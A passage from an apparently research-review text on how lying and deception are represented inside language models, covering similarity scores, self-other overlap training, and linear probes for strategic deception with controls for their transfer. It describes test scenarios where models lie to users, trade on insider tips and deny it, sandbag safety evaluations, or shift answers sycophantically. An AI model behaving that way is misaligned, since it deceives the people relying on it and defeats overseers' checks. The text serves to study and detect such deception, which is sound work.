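Directions estimated from a few hundred examples contain noise, which lowers the cosine between them even when the true directions are identical. To measure this effect, a researcher can estimate the instructed-lying direction from two separate sets of instructed lies and compare the two estimates. Suppose their cosine is 0.8, the same check in the unprompted context also gives 0.8, and the cosine across contexts is 0.6. With sets of equal size and independent noise, the true cosine across contexts would be about 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.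 The directions being compared should also come from the same method. In the formality example from Marks and Tegmark, the difference of means and the logistic regression weights were 45 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.71) within a single dataset.

CKA can be high even for unrelated activations when there are fewer items than dimensions. For two sets of $n$ unrelated random activations in $D$ dimensions, it is about $D/(D+n)$, which is 0.99 for 100 items and 8192 dimensions. Random activations in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each table of dot products has small entries except on its diagonal, which holds each item's dot product with itself. The diagonal entries are large and nearly equal, so the two tables look alike. RSA leaves out the diagonal and would score about 0 on the same data. Real activations are less spread out than random ones, so the inflation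 is usually smaller, and corrected versions of CKA remove it. Shuffling the pairing between the two contexts and recomputing the score shows how much inflation remains in a given dataset.

### Can a high score show that two states do the same job?

The three toy networks had identical activations but different later weights, so it is easy to construct similar activations without a shared function. It is just as easy to construct a shared function with less similar activations. For example, a network could represent four items at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) and output the first coordinate. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 doesn't change the output, because the network doesn't use that coordinate, but RSA between the old and new activations is only 0.50.

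Braun and colleagues, who arranged the hidden activations of a working network into an elephant, also studied how this freedom affects standard similarity measures. They randomly varied the weights of small linear networks among settings that all solve the training task perfectly. When the hidden activations could include information irrelevant to the task, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, both between networks computing the same function and between networks computing different ones. Scores were stable for two narrower families of solutions, one that minimises the size of the hidden activations and the outgoing weights, and one that minimises the size of all the weights. However, a network from one family and a network from the other had an imperfect similarity score even when both computed the same function.

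Trained networks may be closer to the economical families, because resistance to noise in the weights favours hidden activations with nothing unused. In a linear network that computes $W_2W_1X$ from inputs $X$, such noise adds an expected error proportional to

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

once the amount of noise in each layer is suitably scaled. The first term is there because noise in an outgoing weight gets multiplied by the activation it acts on. In toy network 2, the weight on the unused coordinate $g$ is 0. If noise pushes it to 0.1, the output shifts by 0.1 on every lie. Deleting $g$ removes that risk. Noise in the inputs creates no such pressure, because its effect depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same however the hidden activations look. Braun and colleagues also found that good performance on new data doesn't force hidden activations to reflect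 the task.

So how a network was trained matters when interpreting similarity scores. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights could have the same effect as weight noise. Many developers use such methods, which is a reason to expect similarity scores to carry some information about function in trained networks, though not a guarantee that they do in any particular comparison.

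None of this conflicts with the proof in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, because "functional" there refers to the information that activations preserve for a task. Two sets of activations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither adds anything about $Y$ once the other is known:

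$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0.$$

The practical test is *stitching*, in which a researcher trains a small map, called a stitcher, from the first set of activations to the second, then feeds its output into the later layers that normally take the second set. Testing both directions matters because one set may contain everything in the other and more.

In the example with perpendicular axes, a stitcher that rotates by 90 degrees makes the items from context B fully usable by a component that takes the first coordinate, so the two contexts are functionally similar by this definition. But the model itself contains no stitcher, so a later component that takes the first coordinate still gets four zeros in context B.

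*Bridging* reports 12,459 comparisons of layers across 58 image classifiers. As similarity approached 1, the chance that stitching recovered more than 95% of the original accuracy approached certainty, but high functional similarity was also common at low representational similarity. On the simpler architectures, CKA and RSA closely tracked how well a rotation plus a rescaling could reconstruct one set of activations from the other, with an $R^2$ above 0.9 for each. The guarantee holds only at a perfect score, however, and real scores are never perfect. If one coordinate has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, a reconstruction that misses the second entirely still explains 99% of the variance, even though the second coordinate could determine whether the model lies.

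A more promising approach is to calibrate the score against known variation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm. They first change parts of one model that don't causally affect its behaviour, to produce variants that use the same algorithm. They then check whether the model is more similar to its variants than to the other model. If it isn't, the two models differ no more than variants of one algorithm ordinarily do.

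They tested this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, built to follow six known algorithms, with 100 variants of each. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. Similarity can therefore reveal a shared algorithm when researchers know how much similarity varies for irrelevant reasons. However, they needed causal interventions to measure that variation, so the score isn't based on similarity alone.

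### Physical pain and social rejection

Neuroscientists have argued over a very similar inference. In *Does Rejection Hurt?* (2003), Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned people playing a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Being excluded raised activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which also responds to physical pain, and people with larger increases reported more distress.

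*Social Rejection Shares Somatosensory Representations with Physical Pain* (Kross et al., 2011) strengthened the case with a study of 40 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up. In one task, they looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected. In another, they felt painful heat on the forearm. Both tasks raised activity in brain areas associated with the sensory side of pain, as well as the emotional side. The results seemed to show that rejection hurts because it uses the brain's pain system.

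Woo and colleagues (2014), in *Separate Neural Representations for Physical Pain and Social Rejection*, used much the same tasks with 60 participants but analysed the fine-grained pattern of activity. They trained one classifier to distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth and another to distinguish photographs of former partners from photographs of friends. The classifiers were 92% and 80% accurate, respectively, on people outside the training set, but each performed at chance on the other's task. The patterns for pain and rejection were uncorrelated even inside the anterior cingulate.

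Pain and rejection can overlap in a brain scan and still be distinguishable because of how the scanner measures activity. It records the brain in small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Pain and rejection can both raise activity in one voxel through different cells, and both can raise activity across a region in different patterns of voxels. Researchers can record every coordinate of a language model's activations separately, so they don't have to combine signals the way a voxel does. But they can still miss differences in pattern when they average over a region, a set of layers or a set of tokens and report that "the same part of the model" is active.

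The chance-level transfer doesn't quite prove that pain and rejection share nothing. The classifier is trained to separate heat from warmth given everything else that varies, so a modest shared component of unpleasantness could get little weight. The tasks also differed, since one involved skin and the other photographs.

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used a database of more than 10,000 imaging studies to argue that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate is best interpreted as a sign of pain. Wager and colleagues (2016) replied that the region responds during many kinds of task and that the database couldn't support such a specific reading. DeWall and colleagues (2010) tested an intervention instead, and found that people who took the painkiller acetaminophen every day for three weeks reported fewer hurt feelings than people on a placebo. A drug that reduces both physical pain and hurt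 feelings is closer to evidence of a shared effect than of overlapping activity. But acetaminophen acts throughout the brain and could dull the two through separate routes, so the result doesn't settle whether they share a variable.

### Training a model to overlap

Overlap in brain scans also inspired a way of training language models. Unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues reasoned in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) that a model might deceive others less if it represented them more as it represents itself.

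Their method runs the model on two short prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model has the goal of stealing some item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduces the squared distance between the two sets of activations at the output of the attention heads in one chosen layer:

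$$\text{loss}=\operatorname{MSE}(A_{\text{self}},A_{\text{other}}).$$

The prompts don't state what is in any room, and the loss doesn't reward any particular answer.

In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. It knows that one room holds a cheap object and another an expensive one, and it wants to steal the expensive one itself. Bob asks where the expensive object is. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Three models took this test before and after training:

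| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. In the abstract of the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, the rate falls from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same version of Mistral, so the starting rate probably depends a lot on the set-up.

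The effect carried over to rewordings and partly to new stories. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to 0% in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In an escape room, Mistral still deceived 59% of the time, while the two larger models did so 7% and less than 1% of the time.

The training changed behaviour that was not part of the loss, which makes this better evidence than a similarity score alone. The models may have come to treat Bob's interests or questions as their own, or they may have learned to name the room with the expensive object, whoever is asking. The burglar test cannot distinguish these explanations because both predict the same answer.

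On the forum LessWrong, a critic argued for something like the second reading. The critic said that a model asked about itself gives the obvious answer, and that training it to have similar activations in both cases unsurprisingly extends that answer to Bob. Vaiana, a co-author, replied that the result is surprising because the loss is symmetric. It pulls the two sets of activations towards each other and doesn't hold the honest set fixed, so the model could have ended up choosing each room half the time or deceiving in both cases. He also pointed out that the training prompts don't mention rooms, so they have no obvious answer to extend.

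The reply shows that honesty wasn't built into the loss, but not why the model became less deceptive. Making two activations alike doesn't determine what the later layers do with them, and fine-tuning also changes the weights the model uses for every other input. Vaiana acknowledged that the method wasn't compared with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. Another useful control would be to train on pairs about two strangers, say Alice and Bob, with no reference to the model. If deception fell just as far, the overlap between self and other would not be the explanation.

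Other results count against a general merging of self and other. In a scenario where the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, the trained models had to say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma remained 100% accurate, and CalmeRys scored 95.2%. Carauleanu and colleagues welcome this, since a useful assistant has to keep track of who knows and wants what. The result is also to be expected, because the loss applies to what one layer's attention heads add to the residual stream, and the stream can still carry the information that the prompt is about Bob. Vaiana reports that in toy scenarios it is trivial to bring the loss to about zero in a model that still distinguishes self from other.

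Measured overlap also did not follow behaviour closely. Gemma's deception rate fell by more than 90 percentage points while its average self-other distance across the MLP layers (the $m$ terms of the residual stream) stayed at 0.527. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention layers, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67. The training acted directly on one of those layers, so the distance there would probably have fallen whether or not the model's idea of Bob changed.

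They also applied the method to a small simulated agent that is given the location of a goal and can lure a follower into a trap. Average overlap distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones almost perfectly. However, "self" meant that the follower was out of range, and "other" meant that it was nearby. An honest agent heads for the goal in both cases, but a deceptive one has to behave differently when the follower is nearby. Low overlap may therefore show little more than that the agent responds to the follower's presence.

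A later adaptation, *VALCON* (2026), further weakens the evidence that more overlap brings more benefit. It applies the overlap loss to models that both generate answers and judge them, pairing a model's own outputs with outputs from elsewhere. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the extra loss raised accuracy by 5.07 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 18.31 for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.66 for Llama-3-8B. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most, even though the distance between its generating and judging activations fell almost as much without the overlap loss (33%) as with it (37%). In Qwen3-0.6B, the distance fell by 53% with the loss and rose by 11% without it, but the accuracy gain was less than a third as large.

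## What a successful probe transfer shows

A probe transfer can fail in a way that a similarity score can't, because the researcher knows which responses in the new context are deceptive and can check the probe's ranking against them. When the probe passes, the usual argument runs:

1. A probe trained in context A separates the examples in context B.
2. The best explanation is that the probe reads the same property in both contexts.
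3. So the model represents that property in both contexts.

Every step in the argument from a successful probe transfer can be challenged. The probe can appear to work in context B because the examples are mislabeled, or because many meaningless directions would separate them equally well. If it does work, it may be detecting something else that accompanies the label in both contexts, such as the wording of the prompt. Even if it detects the right property, the model may represent that information without using it.

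### From instructed lies to insider trading

The leading positive result comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They presented true statements, such as facts about whales, as responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the two responses were identical, the probe could learn only from how the instruction changed the activations. The researchers also left out the last five tokens of each statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who build on this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that this stops the probe from learning whether the finished statement is true.

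The test settings looked very different. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives a confidential tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

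The insider-trading result is good evidence that the probe detects more than an order to lie, because the scenario contains no such order. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also describe false alarms on completely honest responses, some of which seemed to occur because the scenario was related to deception. They judged that the probe did not perform well enough to be a robust defence. When lies are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Among a million responses that include 100 lies, the probe would catch almost all of the lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

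Chughtai later co-wrote a critique of the labels in such tests, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). Smith and colleagues question whether the trading bot is deceiving anyone. The model was told to play a character, and may be playing a deceptive one without trying to mislead a real person. They give a clearer example from another test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro plays an agent who hides a security breach from the President. It wrote stage directions between its lines, as if it were writing fiction. If the trading bot is similar, both the training data and the test involve playing a deceptive character, and the probe may have detected this role-play. Smith and colleagues accept that such a probe might still detect strategic deception, but argue that nobody can check without reliably labelled examples.

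The training prompts matter too. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Von Klinski and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on false answers from a model playing characters such as a flat-earther. When the honest answers came from the ordinary assistant, the probe trained on instructions scored 0.862 and the one trained on short role-plays scored 0.941. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the scores fell to 0.438 and 0.819. The difference in prompts clearly contributed to the original scores, but the drop doesn't measure exactly how much, because the honest answers were also unlikely under the character prompt and disobeyed it.

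### Perfect transfer from a shared template

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject perfectly separated honest answers from lies in each of the others (AUROC 1.000).

However, every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that detected the invitation would also score 1.000 on every subject. Nyoma makes this point and calls for cautious interpretation. Changing the subject rules out only shortcuts that depend on the subject, so the probe could still rely on the template, which was a much more obvious shortcut.

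Nyoma also tested probes across templates, training them on lies from the fiction game and testing them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. Unlike the earlier probes, these took the activation's cosine similarities to 48 reference prompts as input, so that a probe could also be used on a different model. The mean AUROC was 0.873 when only the template changed and 0.821 when the model family changed too, so some of the signal isn't specific to one template. But both games ask the model to say something false, and the probes might still be detecting that request. Adding a fiction game in which the character tells the truth would help test this.

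The shared feature can also lie in the network instead of the prompt. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A probe learned to distinguish the two copies' activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On exam questions from MMLU, another benchmark, the probe scored above 0.99 for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest.

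The transfer could reflect a general signal of dishonesty, but the two classes of activation came from two different fine-tuned copies of the model. If fine-tuning only added a slightly different constant to each copy's activations, a probe could tell the copies apart on any subject. Zolfaghari checked for this by fine-tuning two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

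Zolfaghari argues that this "fingerprint" is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the cosine between their directions is below 0.05. This is weak evidence, since each pair of fine-tuned copies could differ along its own direction, and the fingerprint of the honest and dishonest copies might look nothing like the control pair's. A constant fingerprint also doesn't explain all the results. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of the TruthfulQA questions, but a constant difference and a general signal of dishonesty should both survive paraphrasing. It is therefore hard to say what the near-perfect transfer to MMLU measured.

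### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested directions on lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording. They used part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest responses that language models produced. In this part, the model sees a hazardous question and has to state whether it knows the answer. A denial is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer.

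For Llama-3.3-70B, the set contains 139 lies and 2,000 honest responses. Of the lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the honest responses. Suppose we give every denial a score of 1 and every other response 0, without looking at any activations. A lie outranks an honest response when only the lie is a denial, and ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore half of one plus the difference between the two shares of denials:

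$$\frac{1 + 125/139 - 135/2000}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.899 - 0.068}{2} \approx 0.916.$$

Al Zami and colleagues compared this with *persona directions*. To build one, they had the model play deceptive and honest roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the honest roles' average from the deceptive roles' average. An existing set of eight deceptive and seven honest roles gave an AUROC of 0.593 at the model's middle layer. Adding four roles that deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts raised the AUROC to 0.912.

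That result does not show a transfer from acting a part to lying about hazardous knowledge, though it would look like one on its own. A direction built only from the ten new roles flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know, so it was detecting denials, whether honest or not.

They next kept only the responses that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. These scores were below 0.733, the upper end of the middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions, even though they seem well above chance.

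Random directions can score this far from 0.5 because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and the activations carry information about the question. If more of the lies were about viruses and more of the honest denials about chemistry, a random direction that leaned even slightly towards viruses would tend to rank the lies higher, and one that leaned towards chemistry would tend to rank them lower. The scores would average 0.5, but individual scores could be far from it. On the full set of 2,139 responses, the band of random scores reached 0.926, so even the persona direction's 0.912 was inside it.

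Al Zami and colleagues also built a *knowledge direction*, without using any lies that the model wrote. They took 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 whose answers nobody could know, such as unrecorded details about real places. After every question they inserted the same scripted denials as the model's reply, then subtracted the average activation for the unknowable questions from the average for the known ones. Here is how it compared with the persona directions on responses with matched wording:

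| Model | Lies / honest denials | Best of three persona directions | Knowledge direction | Top of random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

For Gemma, only the opening sentence was the same, and 34 lies are too few to support a strong conclusion. The knowledge direction is above the random band on the other three models, though only narrowly on Qwen. On Llama, its 95% interval is 0.728 to 0.852, with the lower end just inside the band.

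The persona result isn't uniform either, since one persona direction is above the band on Mistral. An ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.779 on Llama's matched responses, about the same as the knowledge direction. On the full set of lies, that probe's AUROC was 0.936, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's alarm threshold.

The knowledge direction may have nothing to do with lying as such. Any denial by a model that knows the answer is a lie, so among identical denials, the ones where the model knows the answer are also the ones where it is lying. A direction that tracks knowledge would therefore separate the lies from the honest denials even if nothing inside the model marked a response as a lie. Al Zami and colleagues don't claim to have established even that the direction tracks knowledge, because the questions still differed between the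 two groups.

### Controls for a transfer claim

These cases suggest four controls, each aimed at a different rival explanation.

**Matched wording.** A simple first check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This test can be hard to pass. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), probes for whether a file was locked had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.77 for a classifier that counted words. Transfer doesn't remove the problem. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten visible features, such as an answer's length and format, predicted correctness under transfer with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for probes.

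If a text classifier does as well as the probe, that doesn't prove the probe relies on wording, since the model may work out the property from the same words. Comparing lies and honest answers that use the same words is therefore more informative. But some of the text must still differ, because within one model, identical prompts and responses produce identical activations, apart from small numerical errors, and no probe could separate them. In *The Geometry of Lies*, the question differed. Researchers can choose a difference that is unlikely to reveal the label, and then vary it.

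Researchers should vary the training prompts as well. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Two directions built with the same prompt wording but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built with different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37.

A researcher can score perhaps 1,000 random directions on the same activations and check whether the probe does better than nearly all of them. Comparing the probe's score with 0.5 is misleading when the two groups differ in topic, as the matched denials show. A stricter test uses directions that represent something other than the property of interest. Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from a larger collection and divided them into arbitrary groups to produce such directions. On a separate set of Llama's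 lies, the 97.5th percentile of these directions scored 0.955, while their persona direction scored 0.977. Across six datasets, the persona direction's average transfer score was 0.916, compared with 0.828 for the same percentile of arbitrary directions. So the persona direction carries some information specific to honesty and deception, even though its success on lies about knowledge mostly followed the wording.

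**Shuffled labels.** Here the researcher repeats the whole procedure with scrambled training labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) traces such checks to the "control tasks" of Hewitt and Liang (2019), which separate what the activations encode from what a probe can learn by itself. Noël adapted the idea to the difference of means. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two halves of pair $i$, the scrambled direction is

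$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. The published studies that Noël re-examined had scored a direction by its largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer. Taking the best of dozens of layers, in either direction, gives a meaningless direction many chances to look good. The scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

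Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound that correlates with the true labels, because it also breaks that correlation. Zolfaghari's probes passed this test, scoring 0.495 to 0.500 on shuffled labels, even though fine-tuning on unrelated data was enough to make two copies of a model distinguishable.

When fine-tuning has given a model a secret or a tendency to lie, the researcher can run its transcripts through the original model. If a direction built the same way in the original model also separates the transcripts, the information was in the text. Al Zami and colleagues ran this test on a version of Llama that had learned to deny knowing the user's gender. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned model, just above the top of the random band (0.824), and only 0.629 in the original. This suggests a difference in the fine-tuned model's state, though the result didn't replicate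 on Mistral.

For a version of the model that answered falsely whenever a certain kind of greeting appeared, the scores were 0.943 and 0.937. The greeting was visible in the transcript, so the original model's activations carried almost all of the same information. This control needs a suitable second model, which is easy to find when fine-tuning introduced the lie but much harder to find when an ordinary chat model lies.

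The probe has to stay fixed in all of these tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction across conditions and reporting its scores beside those of probes retrained for each condition. Retraining in B shows whether the information is present in B, but not whether the probe from A detects it.

### Information the model may not use

Suppose a transfer passes every control. The same weighted sum then separates deceptive from honest responses in both contexts, which establishes shared information. It also shows that the probe's direction overlaps with the difference between lies and honest answers in B, but the overlap can be small. If the probe's scores in B follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each group, then

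$$\text{AUROC}_B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot v_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction with length 1, $v_B$ is the difference of means in B, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If $v_B$ has length 10 and its cosine with $w$ is 0.2, then $w\cdot v_B$ is 2. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the AUROC is 0.998, even though only 4% of $v_B$'s squared length lies along the probe's direction.

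A successful transfer doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe's score doesn't depend on the weights of the later layers. The probe transferred perfectly in all three toy networks, including the two that ignored the coordinate shared by both kinds of lie. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) accordingly treats such readings as evidence about the vehicle (the activation state itself), not about its content.

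Two of the studies above also tried interventions, and the results were not what one would expect from the probes. Nyoma added the average difference between lies and honest answers to Qwen's activations on eight facts. This never produced a plausible false answer, only uncertain or incoherent text, and subtracting the difference from lying states never restored the true answer. These results give no sign that the model uses this direction, though a test with eight facts and one kind of edit can't rule it out.

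Al Zami and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their persona direction did no better than random directions at separating true from false denials, but adding it to Llama's activations cut the rate at which the model disclosed a hidden fact from 0.48 to 0.20 across 27 role-plays. The steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may control how the model speaks.

A developer who only wants a probe to detect lies may not care whether the model uses the information the probe reads. This matters more if the model will be trained further. When a model's behaviour depends on a quantity, training that preserves the behaviour has to preserve that quantity or replace it with something that serves the same function. But information the model doesn't use could fade or move to another direction while the model went on lying exactly as before, and the developer would need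 new labelled lies to find out that the probe had stopped working.

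## What a failed or reversed probe transfer shows

When a probe trained in context A ranks the examples in context B no better than chance, this does not necessarily mean that the model represents the property differently in B. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) inferred such a difference from failed transfer in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether its answer to a question was correct, using seven datasets that ranged from trivia to biology and school mathematics. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, and the cosine between most pairs of probes was below 0.5. Training on six datasets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh. They concluded that models probably have several irreconcilable "geometries of truth".

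However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets fell only slightly short of the specialised probes. One weighted sum therefore predicted correctness fairly well on every task, and none of the single-task probes had found it. A failed transfer shows that one direction doesn't work in B. To draw a conclusion about the model from that, we would have to assume that the probe found everything in A that could have been shared.

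### Many directions fit the same examples

That assumption is usually false. Suppose a coordinate $g$ is higher by 1 for lies than for honest answers in both contexts, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another coordinate, $a$, is also higher by 1 for lies, but only in context A, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear probe for A weights each coordinate by its difference divided by its noise variance, which gives $g$ a weight of 1 and $a$ a weight of 100. This probe is almost perfect in A. In B, where $a$ adds only noise, the probe's AUROC is 0.53. A probe that used $g$ alone would score 0.76 in both contexts. The model encodes lying in $g$ the same way in both contexts, but training on A puts most of the weight on $a$ because $a$ is less noisy.

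Real probes also have more coordinates than they need. With 8192 numbers per activation and a few hundred examples, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and which one the probe learns depends on the regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and the examples sampled. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with the differences of means from the same examples. The median cosine was about 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Retraining a probe on different questions from the same task also changed its weights. Among five versions of each probe, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the differences of means. Some of the disagreement between probes from different contexts would therefore exist even if the contexts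 were the same.

### Five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues argue that failed and successful transfers are compatible. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that do so in several, and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these.

To test this, Ying and colleagues built datasets for five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical (99 is less than 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical (whether some action is wrong). They added two unusual kinds of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer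 to agree with the expert, they counted that as a lie. In the honest cases, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so they labelled the true ones as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best single-domain probe.

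Ying and colleagues take the success of joint training as confirmation that domain-general directions exist. They do exist in the sense that one weighted sum can read truthfulness everywhere. But as the earlier example of two perpendicular directions showed, a joint probe can succeed without a shared direction. It can even succeed when the two directions partly oppose each other. Suppose lies and honest answers differ by four standard deviations in each of two contexts, along directions separated by some angle, with equal noise in every direction. The best joint probe points halfway between them:

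| Angle between the directions | AUROC in B of a probe from A | AUROC of a joint probe in either context |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.977 |
| 120° | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| 170° | 0.003 | 0.597 |

When the directions for A and B are 120 degrees apart, the probe trained on A ranks B almost completely backwards, yet the joint probe still scores 0.92. Joint training fails only when the directions are nearly opposite, so failure would be strong evidence of a difference, but success is only weak evidence of sharing. The better evidence for sharing in this study is that probes transferred among the five truth types without joint training.

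Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that training a model to be an assistant makes its representation of sycophancy less similar to those of other kinds of falsehood. That may be right, but in two pairs of Qwen models, the similarity between the probes dropped only with stronger regularisation, and a conclusion about the model shouldn't depend on a setting of the probe.

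### A cosine that predicts transfer

Ordinary cosines were a poor guide to which probes would transfer. Most were near zero, even between definitional and empirical truth, where the transfer AUROC was 0.99. Ying and colleagues did much better with a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations, $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

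Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes. Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted the transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

The term $w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B$ is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, and the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8. But the second coordinate barely varies, so the probes give nearly the same scores, and the weighted cosine is 0.998. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8192 dimensions accounted for most of the variation, so probe weights can differ on thousands of coordinates with little effect on the scores.

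This weakens the argument that perpendicular probes imply separate geometries of truth. It also makes the 0.98 less surprising, because if the probe from B ranks B's examples almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate closely with that probe's scores will rank them well too. The measure explains why a transfer succeeded or failed, but it can't replace the transfer test, because computing $w_B$ requires labelled examples from B. Like the other similarity scores, it describes what an observer can read from the activations and doesn't show what the model uses.

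### Erasing the shared directions

Joint training can't reveal directions that work in only one domain, so Ying and colleagues looked for them by erasure. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the removal step is

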